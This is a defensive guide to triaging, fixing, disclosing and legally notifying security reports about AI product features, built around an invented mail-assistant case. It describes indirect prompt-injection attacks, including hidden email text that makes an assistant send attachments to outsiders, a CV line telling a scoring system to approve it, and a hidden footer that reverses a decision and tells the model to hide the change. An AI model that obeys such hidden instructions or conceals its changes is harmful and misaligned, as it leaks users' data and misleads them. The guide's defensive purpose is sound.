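# Handling security reports about AI products, from first report to public statement

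## What a security report about an AI feature is

A security report is a message to the organisation behind a product that someone can make the product violate a security guarantee, usually with steps to demonstrate the problem. Software companies have received such reports for decades and have an established process for handling them, in which they check the claim, fix the product and publish a notice. An AI feature is a part of a product that runs on a machine-learning model, now often a large language model (LLM), which produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Examples include the assistant in a mail program and a coding tool that edits files. Reports about AI features go through the same process as other security reports, but that process relies on assumptions that don't hold for language models, such as that the same input gives the same result each time.

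### The parties and their vocabulary

The vendor is the organisation that offers the product and must respond. The reporter is the person or group outside the product team who tells the vendor about the problem. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, adds the finder and the deployer. The finder discovers the problem and is often also the reporter. The deployer, usually a customer of the vendor, has to install a fix or take some other action. A coordinator helps the others work together, which matters most when a vendor does not answer or when several vendors share a problem. CERT/CC has done this work since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*.

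Many AI features also involve a model supplier, a company that trains a model and rents it to vendors. A vendor that rents its model usually cannot retrain it, so part of any fix may be outside its control. A vendor that runs an assistant on its own servers is also the deployer, and its customers may never notice a change.

A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone break a system's security. The formal definition in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) covers weaknesses that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, and conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy". The word "implicit" is important for AI features because a mail assistant's ability to send files to strangers can count as a vulnerability even if the company never wrote a rule against it.

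"Flaw" is a broader term than "vulnerability". *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a shared reporting system, defines flaws as any conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A chatbot that gives bad mental health advice has a flaw, though probably not a vulnerability. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) instead defines a flaw as unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. This definition is harder to apply when the vendor has documented little of that intent.

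An incident is an event in which harm, loss or a policy violation has occurred. A reporter who demonstrates a problem on their own test account has shown a vulnerability. If an attacker has used the same trick on a customer, there is also an incident, and the vendor may be legally required to notify someone.

The vendor's disclosure policy sets out what people may report, how to report it, and what testing the vendor allows. According to the CVE Program, these policies commonly include expected response times and an embargo, a period in which the problem stays private while the vendor works on a fix. Some also contain a safe harbour, a promise to treat good-faith testing within the rules as authorised and not to sue over it. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel want AI companies to make that promise because broad terms of service, such as a ban on "reverse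 engineering", can deter people from looking for flaws. A bug bounty is a formal programme that rewards finders, typically with money.

Under coordinated disclosure, the reporter tells the vendor privately first and publishes after a fix or an agreed date, because a public warning without a remedy can help attackers more than users. CERT/CC concedes that there is no optimal formula for when to publish, since users also deserve to know about problems in the products they use.

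This process produces two kinds of public record. A CVE identifier is a catalogue number for one vulnerability, which customers and scanning tools can use to refer to it unambiguously. The CVE Program authorises organisations, many of them vendors, to assign the numbers. An advisory is a notice that describes a vulnerability, the versions affected and the remedy. CERT/CC's *The Librarian does not secure its interface* (2026) is an advisory on six problems in the tools of an AI assistant for mail and calendars. Four of the problems have CVE identifiers.

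### Indirect prompt injection

Many of these reports involve an attack that exploits how an LLM application works. The application assembles a text, called the prompt, and passes it to the model. For a mail assistant, the prompt contains the vendor's standing instructions, the user's request and the messages to summarise. The model processes it all as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts which token comes next. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attributes the problem to the model's lack of a built-in distinction between instructions and data. In the article's example, a candidate applies to a recruiter whose system scores CVs, and hides a line in the CV telling the system to approve it. The model may follow that line as if the recruiter had written it.

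In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file, and an AI system that reads them obeys them as if they came from its user. The attacker doesn't need access to the system, as they would to type instructions into it directly, and only has to place text where the system will later read it. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023) gave the first systematic account of this kind of attack.

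Security engineers tend to compare prompt injection with SQL injection, in which a database runs text typed into a web form as a command. Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database engine separately, so the engine cannot run the text as a command. David C considers the comparison dangerous because LLMs have no equally reliable defence and may never get one. Developers can train a model to prioritise the vendor's instructions, mark outside text as data or scan for suspicious phrases, but these measures only make a successful attack less likely. He advises buyers to beware of products whose makers claim to "stop" prompt injection.

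Tools turn a wrong reading into a wrong action. A vendor gives the model a list of functions, such as searching a mailbox or sending a message. When the model's output names one of these functions and fills in the details, ordinary program code runs it. An attacker who controls the output therefore controls the tool, and David C tells designers to assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to it. He also passes on a design rule from a public exchange between two developers, that a model should have no more privileges than the party whose text it is processing. For example, a model processing a stranger's email should not be able to send mail from the customer's account, because the stranger would not be allowed to do so.

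Taking tools away from an agent (an LLM system that acts through tools) works where it is possible. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an agent without the ability to send email cannot send any for an attacker. But the attacker may want the same tool the user needs, as *AttriGuard* (2026) points out. An assistant asked to reply to a message must be able to send mail, so the safeguard has to check the mail's recipient and contents.

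An assistant can also cause harm without sending a message. The test tasks in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) include documents with a hidden footer that reverses the decision in the text, for example from reject to accept, and carries an instruction not to mention the change. The user gets a plausible summary with the wrong decision. Other tasks in the paper have no attacker. The user asks for an ordinary email or upload, and the material for it happens to contain passwords. A vendor that learns only that its assistant "leaked a secret" cannot yet tell whether the cause was an attack or a carelessly designed feature.

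### An invented case: the mail assistant

In this made-up case, a vendor offers a mail service with an assistant that summarises messages. The assistant runs on a model from an outside supplier, can open attachments and can send mail for the user. The vendor states on its website that the assistant "is protected against hidden instructions". This is a release claim, a public statement that a product or version is secure, tested, protected against an attack, or fixed.

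A reporter tells the vendor that she sent her own test account an email containing a paragraph of white text on a white background, then asked the assistant for a summary. The assistant produced the summary but also sent an attachment from the mailbox to an outside address named in the hidden paragraph. This happened in three of her ten attempts.

Her message describes a vulnerability but does not establish an incident, because both accounts were hers. To find out whether anyone has used the trick on customers, the vendor needs logs of what the assistant processed and which tools it called. The report also casts doubt on the sentence on the website, depending on how one reads "protected". A customer will probably take it to mean that the attack does not work, while an engineer may have meant that the product contains a filter.

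### What sets it apart from a report about ordinary software

The first oddity is that the reported steps worked only three times in ten. A conventional bug usually appears whenever someone repeats the right steps. Cattell and colleagues argue that models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states, and that a single bad output may be just an expected error, like a spam filter missing one email. A report becomes valuable, they argue, when it describes a repeatable way around the filter. They allow that some failures are unacceptable even once, and a private attachment reaching a stranger's inbox is surely one of them.

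The useful measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Longpre and Appel recommend that reports about a model's outputs state how often the bad output appears. If the true rate for the mail assistant is 30 per cent and the attempts are independent, a tester who tries three times has about one chance in three of seeing no successful attack. At the same rate, an attacker who sends ten emails has a 97 per cent chance of at least one success. A failure to reproduce an attack therefore means little unless we know how many times the tester tried.

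It can be hard to establish exactly what the reporter tested. Buyers of ordinary software can often look up a version number, but Cattell and colleagues note that users of a hosted model do not see its version, and that nobody can reproduce the problem after the vendor has repaired it. The model can also change for reasons unconnected with the report. If the mail assistant behaves well on Thursday, the vendor may have fixed it, the supplier may have swapped the model, or the result may be due to chance. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the model, its version, the access channel and the location to act on a report, but most reporting forms collect only the model's name.

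The cause is also harder to identify. In the invented case, the model followed text it should have treated as data, but other parts of the system contributed too. The vendor's prompt may have included the email without marking it as outside text. The sending tool could email any address without asking the user, and a network rule blocking unknown recipients would have stopped the attachment whatever the model did. Each of these problems has a different fix, and perhaps a different team or company responsible for it. Changing the tool's permission might take a day, whereas retraining the model is up to its supplier.

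Vendors sometimes doubt whether such behaviour is a vulnerability. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) argues that a command that leaks sensitive data is one, whether it arrives by SQL injection or through an LLM. The CVE Program likewise forbids its numbering authorities to decide whether to assign an identifier based solely on the type of technology, and it names artificial intelligence as an example. Under another of its rules, however, bypassing an inherently imperfect detection technique should not normally count as a vulnerability in itself. A reporter who shows only that text got through a filter therefore has a weaker case than one who shows that the attachment left the mailbox.

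Finally, one problem may affect several products. Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at the Software Engineering Institute, points out in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that flaws often transfer between similar AI systems, and that a reporter who finds one in one product rarely checks the others. The mail vendor should therefore ask whether its calendar assistant uses the same prompt and tools, and whether the model supplier needs to know about the flaw.

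Shared causes also make it harder to assign CVE identifiers. Under the CVE Program's rules, products that share vulnerable code share one identifier. When products are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality, each known vulnerable implementation gets its own identifier if there is a secure way to use that functionality, and they all share one if there isn't. Prompt injection could lead to disputes over which case applies, since a supplier can argue that a careful vendor would have restricted the tools.

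### The response, in order

The sequence below begins with the public claim because the vendor can withdraw a sentence before it knows the cause. Preservation comes early because the system may change within days. For the mail assistant the steps look like this:

1. **Stop the claims in doubt.** The vendor takes the sentence about hidden instructions off its website, and out of sales material, until it knows whether the sentence is true.
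2. **Preserve.** The vendor stores the original message under restricted access, records the model and settings in use, and makes a sanitised report. This is a working copy without personal data, secrets and needless attack detail, but with enough left to test from.
3. **Assign.** One named person, the report owner, answers for the report until it is closed.
4. **Reproduce with permission.** Authorised reproduction means repeating the behaviour with written permission, on systems and data the tester may use. Here that means test mailboxes with dummy attachments, and enough attempts to estimate a rate.
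5. **Fix.** The vendor changes whatever allowed the attachment to leave, which may be the tool's permission rather than the model, and checks its other products for the same weakness.
6. **Add a regression case.** The vendor turns the report into a stored test and runs it again on later versions, including after the supplier changes the model, to see whether the problem has returned.
7. **State publicly.** Only now does the vendor announce that it has fixed the problem, with an advisory if customers need to act or to work out whether they were exposed. Any new sentence about protection on the website should claim no more than the tests support.

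## What standards and response guides prescribe

Most of the seven steps resemble procedures that software companies already follow. Vulnerability-handling standards cover the process from the first report of a weakness until the vendor has published a fix and an advisory. Incident response guides begin when something goes wrong in a running system and end after the team has restored service and reviewed what happened. A vendor with a report about an AI feature may need both, because at first it doesn't know whether an attacker has already exploited the weakness.

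Experts wrote these documents from experience, and none of the documents measures whether vendors that follow the advice fix problems sooner or expose fewer customers. Where the documents agree, they show what practitioners believe, which is useful but weaker evidence than a test.

### From report to advisory

Two joint standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) describe how to handle security reports. ISO/IEC 29147 (ISO, 2018) covers how a vendor receives reports from outsiders and tells users about a remedy. Its annexes contain sample policies and messages. ISO/IEC 30111 (ISO, 2019) covers the work inside the company between receiving a report and announcing a remedy. Its phases are preparation, receipt, verification, remediation development, release and post-release. *EN ISO/IEC 30111:2020* (CEN, 2020)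 adopts that text without changes as a European standard.

ISO/IEC 30111 has separate clauses for the product division, for customer support and public relations, and for legal advice. According to Security Boulevard's *And Don't Forget ISO/IEC 30111* (2021), a summary of the standard, the product security team passes a report to the product division, the two develop a remedy together, and customer support sends the advisory. This works well if it is clear which division a report belongs to. A report about the mail assistant could belong to the mail team, which built the sending tool, or to the model team, which writes the assistant's prompts and deals with the outside supplier.

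CERT/CC added phases to ISO's list to match what its staff had seen. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* starts earlier, with the researcher's discovery, and includes ranking each report against other waiting reports. CERT/CC also warns that phases can recur, since each recipient of a case may need to validate the report for itself. This is a real problem for AI features, because a model supplier that receives the mail report may fail to reproduce an attack that works only sometimes. According to its *Acknowledgements*, the guide draws on more than three decades of handling vulnerabilities, and nearly all of that work came before LLM products.

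The *Product Security Incident Response Team (PSIRT) Services Framework* (2018), published by the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), lists the services that a product security team should be able to provide. FIRST states in a notice that the framework describes what it "believes are best practices". In the later version 1.1, FIRST separates qualification (deciding whether a report counts as a vulnerability) from reproduction. This is useful for AI features because a team can agree that an attack happened but disagree about whether it is a vulnerability. FIRST also separates planning the release of a remedy from making the remedy, and both from disclosure.

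ISO/IEC 30111 and ISO/IEC 29147 are both under revision. Comments on a working draft of ISO/IEC 30111 closed on 25 February 2026. The 2019 edition applies to vendors, whereas the draft applies to "anyone involved in handling vulnerabilities" and has "disclosure" in its title. ISO has registered a revision of ISO/IEC 29147 with a similarly wider audience. The wider wording would include a coordinator, or a company that deploys someone else's AI assistant. The abstract of the ISO/IEC 30111 draft does not mention AI.

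### When something has already gone wrong

In the United States, the usual reference for incident response is SP 800-61, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Revision 3 (2025) replaced the older linear procedure with a set of outcomes under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry project called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), summarises this change and adds AI-specific duties under each function. Under "govern", for example, contracts should define what a model supplier must do in an incident.

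The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit best known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published its *GenAI Incident Response Guide* in 2025. OWASP and CoSAI both arrange their advice by the older phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and review. They probably do so because responders can follow phases more easily than outcomes.

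Their main addition is a list of what to record. CoSAI asks responders to record the prompt, the output, the model's name and version, the retrieved documents, every tool call and an identifier that links them. The mail vendor would search these records for other victims. CoSAI also tells responders to make forensic copies before containment, because clearing an assistant's memory or changing its prompt can destroy evidence.

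OWASP defines "incident" more broadly than most security teams do. Its definition includes "risk-elevating outcomes", and its examples include EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have let a crafted email extract company data, although no customer was compromised. A vendor that adopts this definition will start its incident procedure for the mail assistant on the first day, rather than first searching its logs for a victim. Starting early takes staff time, but it lets the vendor preserve the logs before they expire, which seems worthwhile for an attack that can leak private files.

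Incident guides are weaker on how vendors learn of problems. CoSAI's summary plan lists internal reports, user complaints and vendor alerts as example intake channels but omits outside researchers. Yet one of CoSAI's own case studies is the 2019 Capital One breach, in which data on more than 106 million people was stolen. The bank learned of the theft through an outsider's disclosure. A vendor with only an incident plan therefore still needs the process for receiving vulnerability reports that ISO/IEC 29147 describes.

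### Rating severity

Triage means deciding whether a report is valid, how severe the problem is and what to work on first. To rate severity, security teams commonly use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which FIRST maintains. An analyst answers a fixed set of questions about the vulnerability, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Serious AI vulnerabilities can receive high scores. EchoLeak, for example, received 9.3, according to OWASP.

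Two of the questions fit the mail assistant badly. One is whether the attack needs a user to take part. The customer has to ask for a summary, but that is normal use, and some assistants summarise new mail without being asked. The other is whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, which must be rated as either low or high complexity. An attack that works three times in ten for unknown reasons doesn't clearly fit either rating.

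These judgements change the result. Suppose the analyst uses version 3.1 to score the attack as reachable over the network, needing no account, and seriously harming confidentiality but nothing else, with no effect beyond the vulnerable product. If the analyst decides that no user takes part and that complexity is low, the score is 7.5, or high. If the analyst decides that a user must take part and that complexity is high, the score is 5.3, or medium. Neither score is based on the attack success rate, so a filter that cut the rate from 30 per cent to 3 per cent might not change the score.

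OWASP proposes a different scale for incidents, summarised in *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026). The team scores five kinds of impact from 1 (low) to 4 (critical): the AI's functioning, data, availability, reputation and finance, and remediation effort. The highest score becomes the overall severity, so low scores elsewhere can't hide a data leak. But a nearly harmless problem would also rank as critical if it took great effort to fix. I would use the remediation score for planning and leave it out of the maximum.

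OWASP sets deadlines for what the response must achieve. In its example for a critical incident, the team starts containment within 15 minutes, removes the cause within four hours and restores the service within eight. The mail vendor could switch off the sending tool in 15 minutes. Four hours is unrealistic if removing the cause means making the model immune to hidden instructions, but it may be enough to restrict where the tool can send mail.

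Severity should also reflect what the attacker could have reached. Meghnagi and colleagues, consultants at Deloitte Italy, recommend asking which documents the assistant could retrieve, which tools it could call and which other systems relied on its output. The reporter moved one attachment from her own test account, but the vendor should base its rating on what a real mailbox may contain, such as contracts, medical letters and password resets.

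### One owner and a responsibility matrix

Meghnagi and colleagues write that an AI incident "naturally has at least four owners": the security operations centre (the team that watches for attacks), the AI platform team, the application owner and the privacy or legal office. Each has a reasonable claim to the problem but can also reasonably assume that another is dealing with it. This is a reason to give each report a single owner, who doesn't have to do all the work but must always know who is doing it and what is late.

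A responsibility matrix records who does what. The common form is RACI, which stands for responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. The responsible person or team does the task. The accountable one makes the final decision and answers for the result. Those consulted give advice beforehand, and those informed are told about it. Each task should have exactly one accountable person or team, because two could make conflicting final decisions.

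OWASP recommends an owner for every critical AI system in production, with a backup contact and an escalation path. This helps with routing but does not settle who owns a report that involves two systems. The guides also differ on who can shut down a model. In CoSAI's sample matrix, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline. OWASP gives the decision on rollback or a kill switch to a "model governance lead", while its sample chart makes an engineering lead accountable for the staff who carry out rollbacks. Any of these arrangements can work if the vendor chooses one before an attack.

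CoSAI's matrix has a more serious problem in the row for external communications, where the AI engineers are only informed. The communications team writes the statement, legal is accountable for it, and the incident commander advises. The engineers are the ones who know how often the attack still works after the fix, so a statement drafted without them can easily promise too much.

A matrix for the mail assistant might name a person in product security as the report owner, who holds every A in that column.

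| Task | Product security | Mail team | Model team | Legal | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take down the sentence about hidden instructions | A | I | I | C | R |
| Store the original and make the sanitised report | A, R | C | C | C | – |
| Rate severity | A, R | C | C | C | I |
| Reproduce the attack in test mailboxes | A | C | R | C | – |
| Restrict the sending tool | C | A, R | C | I | I |
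| Tell the model supplier | A | I | R | C | – |
| Add the regression case | A | C | R | – | – |
| Publish the advisory and any new claim | A | C | C | C | R |
| Close the report | A, R | C | C | I | I |

The mail team is accountable for changing the tool because it runs that code and has to deal with customers whose mail stops working. It does not rate severity, since a team with a release date has a reason to prefer a low rating. CoSAI's matrix for maintaining response playbooks instead makes product managers accountable for defining severity and priority. Product managers know what an outage costs the business, but the mail team can supply that knowledge as an adviser.

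The legal team advises on reproducing the problem because testers need permission, and on the advisory because the law may set deadlines for telling regulators and customers. CoSAI also gives legal the final decision on public wording, but I have not. The argument for it is that a careless admission can be expensive. A reasonable compromise would let legal delay a new statement, but not the removal of an old one that the vendor no longer believes.

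A small vendor won't have five departments. For companies with fewer than 200 employees, OWASP suggests a group of five to seven people, in which a security analyst also serves as the AI security specialist and an engineer alternates between product work and being on call. The matrix is still useful for these companies because it shows when the same person is both fixing the problem and deciding whether the fix is good enough.

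The model supplier also needs an entry, or at least a contract. CoSAI divides duties between providers, who handle the model's robustness and standard guardrails, and consumers, who handle prompts, filtering within the application and incident detection. The mail vendor is both, because CoSAI counts agent developers as providers and application developers as consumers. Neither list covers what the tools are allowed to do, which is the most promising place for a fix in the mail assistant.

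### Closing a report, and disputes over it

The sample matrices from CoSAI and OWASP have no row for closing a report, so the vendor has to write its own rule. For the mail vendor, I would let the report owner close it with written reasons that cover what changed, how many times testers tried the attack afterwards, how often it worked, where the regression case is, and what the vendor has told the reporter. If the reason is "not a vulnerability", someone outside the mail team should also sign. People rarely look at closed reports, so closing one wrongly can leave a vulnerability in place for a long time.

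The head of product security should be able to overrule a closure. The mail team's manager can object to a report staying open but can't close it. If the reporter disputes the decision or sends new evidence, someone who did not make the first decision should review the report. This takes little effort and covers the likely case that the first analyst tried the attack twice and gave up.

Suppose each team thinks the report belongs to the other. The mail team says its tool did exactly what the model requested. The model team replies that any model will sometimes follow hidden text, so the tool should have asked the customer before sending a file to a stranger. Both are right about the facts, and the argument could last for weeks. The report owner keeps the report until a named person on one team agrees in writing to make the repair. If nobody has agreed after one working day, the head of product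 security decides. Meanwhile, the mail team blocks attachments to unknown addresses, which doesn't require agreement about whose fault it was.

### A prompt-injection playbook, from triage to recovery

A playbook is a prepared sequence of actions for one kind of attack. CoSAI publishes several in CACAO, a format that lets software carry out some of the steps. Under CoSAI's general workflow, responders confirm the event, classify it, find the affected components and set a priority before they start the prompt injection playbook. For the mail assistant, they would record an indirect prompt injection that reaches the sending tool and may expose customers' attachments.

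The playbook starts with a software scan of user input, retrieved documents and the agent's configuration for known attack templates. If the scan finds none, the playbook ends. Otherwise, the response depends on where the text came from. For text that a user typed, the team suspends the session and a person reviews the prompt history. For text from the web, the system applies stricter checks to the retrieved document, ranks it lower or removes content from it. For text in an agent's configuration, the team takes the agent offline. In all three cases, the security operations centre receives an alert and someone logs the event before the playbook ends.

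The mail report may fail at the first step. If the reporter's hidden paragraph matches no known template, the scan finds nothing and the process stops, even though a person has already shown that the attack works. A vendor should let a credible report skip the scan. At the branch, an email is closest to the web case, so the vendor would filter that message. However, the next attacker can write a different one, and the assistant can still send attachments to anyone.

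CoSAI's playbook for a conventional cloud attack covers a case where someone tricks a server into revealing its temporary credentials and uses them to read stored files. The team first isolates the server and revokes the credentials. It then removes excessive permissions, works out which files were taken and how much data they contained, notifies regulators and affected customers, and records the root cause. CoSAI's prompt-injection playbook deals mainly with the hostile text and includes none of those later steps. This seems backwards to me, because cutting the assistant's permissions matters more here than in the cloud case, given how unreliable filters are against prompt injection.

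CoSAI's general workflow includes much of what the playbook omits. For agents, it recommends disabling tools and checking that each has only the privileges it needs. Before the service returns, testers try to reproduce the attack and attempt new ones. The team then restores functions gradually, with leadership approval at key stages and closer monitoring. The mail vendor might restore summaries first, then replies to existing contacts, and finally attachments to new addresses. The team also holds a review within one to two weeks.

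In its announcement, CoSAI (2025) called the playbooks "immediately usable by security operations teams", but I doubt that this one is. Its type is "incident-response" and it has steps of the type "decision", and neither is in the lists of CACAO types that CoSAI gives in the same document. Software that accepts only the listed types might refuse to run it. A vendor could still use it as a draft, but should try it on a test system first.

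### Agreement and gaps

The documents agree most closely on the middle of the process, when responders verify the report. ISO has a verification phase, CERT/CC validates reports before anyone acts, FIRST lists reproduction as a service, and OWASP assigns an analyst to reproduce malicious prompts. CoSAI adds that responders should keep the raw output, because the model may not produce it again. Meghnagi and colleagues rely mainly on replay, which means reconstructing events from logs instead of running the attack again. The mail vendor needs both replay and reproduction, because replay can show what happened to a customer last week but not whether the fix works.

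The guides differ more on regression tests. CoSAI's workflow calls for trying the attack again before service is restored and, in general terms, for feeding lessons into automated release checks, but it has no step for storing the reported attack as a permanent test. ISO/IEC 30111 has a post-release phase but no separate heading for regression tests. Meghnagi and colleagues explicitly tell the vendor to keep a standing set of attacks and ordinary tasks, run it after every fix, and release nothing that fails. They include ordinary tasks because a stricter prompt can stop the assistant from doing legitimate work.

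Under their rule, the mail vendor still has to decide what "fails" means for an attack that works only sometimes. A check tied to the vendor's own releases would also miss changes the supplier makes to the model.

The largest gap concerns claims that are already public. OWASP's advice on crisis communication covers a single spokesperson, staff training and a route for approving statements. CoSAI recommends prepared templates and clear communication with affected users. These measures deal with new statements, but neither OWASP's communication advice nor CoSAI's response workflow includes a search for existing claims that the report has put in doubt. The mail vendor could therefore follow both and still advertise protection against hidden instructions until the repair is finished. This may be partly because the people who maintain such claims have little role in the process. OWASP's sample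 chart lists marketing only once, among the teams to inform about the product owner's decisions.

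## What the law requires to be notified, and when

A vendor can choose its own deadlines for reproducing and fixing a problem, but the law sometimes sets the deadline for telling an authority about it. The shortest deadline that could apply to the mail assistant is 24 hours. The main laws in the EU, California and New York usually require a notice only after someone has used the attack on a customer or private data has reached the wrong person. A researcher's demonstration that an attack works is not enough by itself.

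### A demonstration is not yet an attack

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. It defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one with "reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it" without the system owner's permission. The reporter who attacked her own test account was not a malicious actor. A recital, an explanatory passage before the Act's articles, confirms that notification should not be mandatory for vulnerabilities found in good-faith testing.

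The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, uses a different test. It defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. Motive doesn't matter, so if an email tricks the assistant into sending someone's medical letter to a stranger, that is a personal data breach even if the email's sender meant it as a harmless experiment. A researcher who reads another customer's mail in good faith has also caused one. But if an attacker steals a file of engineering drawings that names nobody, the vendor has an actively exploited vulnerability and perhaps no personal data breach.

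Under both laws, the time limit for reporting starts when the company becomes "aware". Under the European Commission's draft CRA guidance of March 2026, a manufacturer should immediately assess any possible problem it hears about from a customer, a journalist or anyone else. It becomes aware when this initial assessment gives it a "reasonable degree of certainty" that someone is exploiting the vulnerability. The Commission adopted the final guidance in July 2026, and *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, notes that the guidance ties "aware" to the existing guidelines on GDPR breaches. One investigation can therefore start both time limits at the same moment.

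Another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, warns that a customer complaint or media report "starts the clock in the same way" as the company's own discovery. This is right if the complaint already contains good evidence of an attack. If it only describes a weakness, the vendor assesses it first, and the clock starts when the assessment finds exploitation. The draft guidance doesn't set a number of hours for the assessment, so a slow vendor could gain several days over a diligent one. But the guidance stresses prompt action, and a vendor that didn't search its logs for a week would have trouble defending the delay.

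The vendor also needs its own record of when it became aware of an exploited vulnerability. The EU's reporting platform does not yet record this, according to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) from cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the Act. The report owner should write down when the report arrived, when the log search began, what the search found and when the vendor reached its conclusion.

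For the mail assistant, the search should look for emails after which the assistant sent a file to an address that appeared in the email's hidden text. The results will include the reporter's three successful tests, which don't count. A match on another account needs a second check, because another researcher may have been testing their own mailbox. If the vendor keeps logs for 30 days and launched the assistant a year ago, an empty result doesn't cover the first eleven months. The vendor then lacks the certainty that would start a notification deadline, but it shouldn't tell anyone that no customer was affected.

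The time limit for notification also keeps running if the vendor's testers can't reproduce the attack. If the logs show that a customer's file went to a stranger, the vendor already knows about the leak.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

Article 14 places the reporting duty on the manufacturer. The manufacturer is whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name, even for free. The duty has applied since 11 September 2026, although most of the Act applies only from 11 December 2027. Jones Day (2026) points out that the duty also covers products that were on the market before 11 December 2027.

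For an actively exploited vulnerability, the manufacturer sends three notices:

1. **An early warning within 24 hours** of becoming aware. Where applicable, it lists the EU countries in which the manufacturer knows the product is available.
2. **A fuller notification within 72 hours** of becoming aware. It gives general information about the product, the vulnerability and the exploit, along with any measures that the manufacturer has taken or that users can take.
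3. **A final report within 14 days** after a corrective or mitigating measure is available. It covers severity and impact, any available information about the attacker, and details of the remedy.

Severe incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due within a month of the 72-hour notification. The Act's definition of "severe" is broad and includes incidents capable of harming a product's ability to protect sensitive data. The recital describes a narrower case, in which an attack on the manufacturer's own development or update process puts users at risk. A theft through hidden instructions fits better under exploited vulnerabilities.

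The manufacturer files through a single platform run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The notice goes to ENISA and to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), normally in the country where the manufacturer makes most of its security decisions. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated in October 2026, states that a notice sent to the wrong CSIRT may be invalid and have to be resubmitted. Staff also need personal accounts with multi-factor authentication, which are easier to create in advance than when a deadline is close.

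Manufacturers don't have to report exploitation they already knew about before 11 September. But ENISA says they must report exploitation they learn of after that date, even if the vulnerability itself is old and already known. A vendor that closed a prompt-injection report in 2025 may therefore have to notify if it later finds a victim when searching its logs.

Whether the mail vendor is covered depends on how it supplies the service. Orrick notes that software that users only access remotely regularly falls outside the Act, so a mail service that runs entirely in the browser probably has no CRA duty. A phone app, by contrast, is a product the customer installs. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, server software counts as part of the product if the app needs it for one of its functions and the manufacturer designed it or had it built to order. The assistant's server code would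 probably qualify. The rented model probably wouldn't, because the supplier offers it to many customers, but the vendor would still have to assess the risks it brings. This result is odd because the attack and the damage are the same in the app and in the browser.

A browser-only vendor may still have security deadlines. The NIS 2 Directive, another EU cybersecurity law, covers cloud services and requires its own 24-hour and 72-hour notices for significant incidents. Member states apply it through national laws, so the vendor has to check the national law that governs it.

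### Personal data under the GDPR

The GDPR has applied since May 2018. Article 33 binds the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. The controller must report a personal data breach to its data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. A controller that reports after 72 hours must explain the delay. If the risk to people is high, Article 34 also requires the controller to tell the people affected without undue delay.

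A mail vendor is likely to be the controller for much of its handling of private customers' data. When it runs mail for a company, the company is usually the controller and the vendor is a processor, which handles data on the company's behalf. A processor must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay, and the controller then decides whether to notify the authority. If a leak affects 400 business customers, the vendor may have to notify each of them before they can meet their own deadlines.

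The people at risk may not be customers, because a leaked attachment can contain a colleague's salary or a relative's diagnosis. So the vendor has to find out what was in the file as well as whose mailbox it came from.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the 72-hour deadline to 96 hours and limiting notices to high-risk breaches. A vendor should plan for 72 hours unless it has confirmed that the change is in force.

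### AI laws with a higher threshold

The EU AI Act has two reporting duties. Under Article 73, providers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. A serious incident involves death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report once it has established a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

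A general mail assistant is not normally high-risk, but the CV-scoring system in David C's example would be, because the Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Article 73 should have little practical effect before those dates.

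The second duty applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models. Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 has required them to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The voluntary general-purpose AI code of practice sets specific deadlines, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved: two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. This duty could apply to the mail vendor's model supplier, but not to a vendor that only rents the model.

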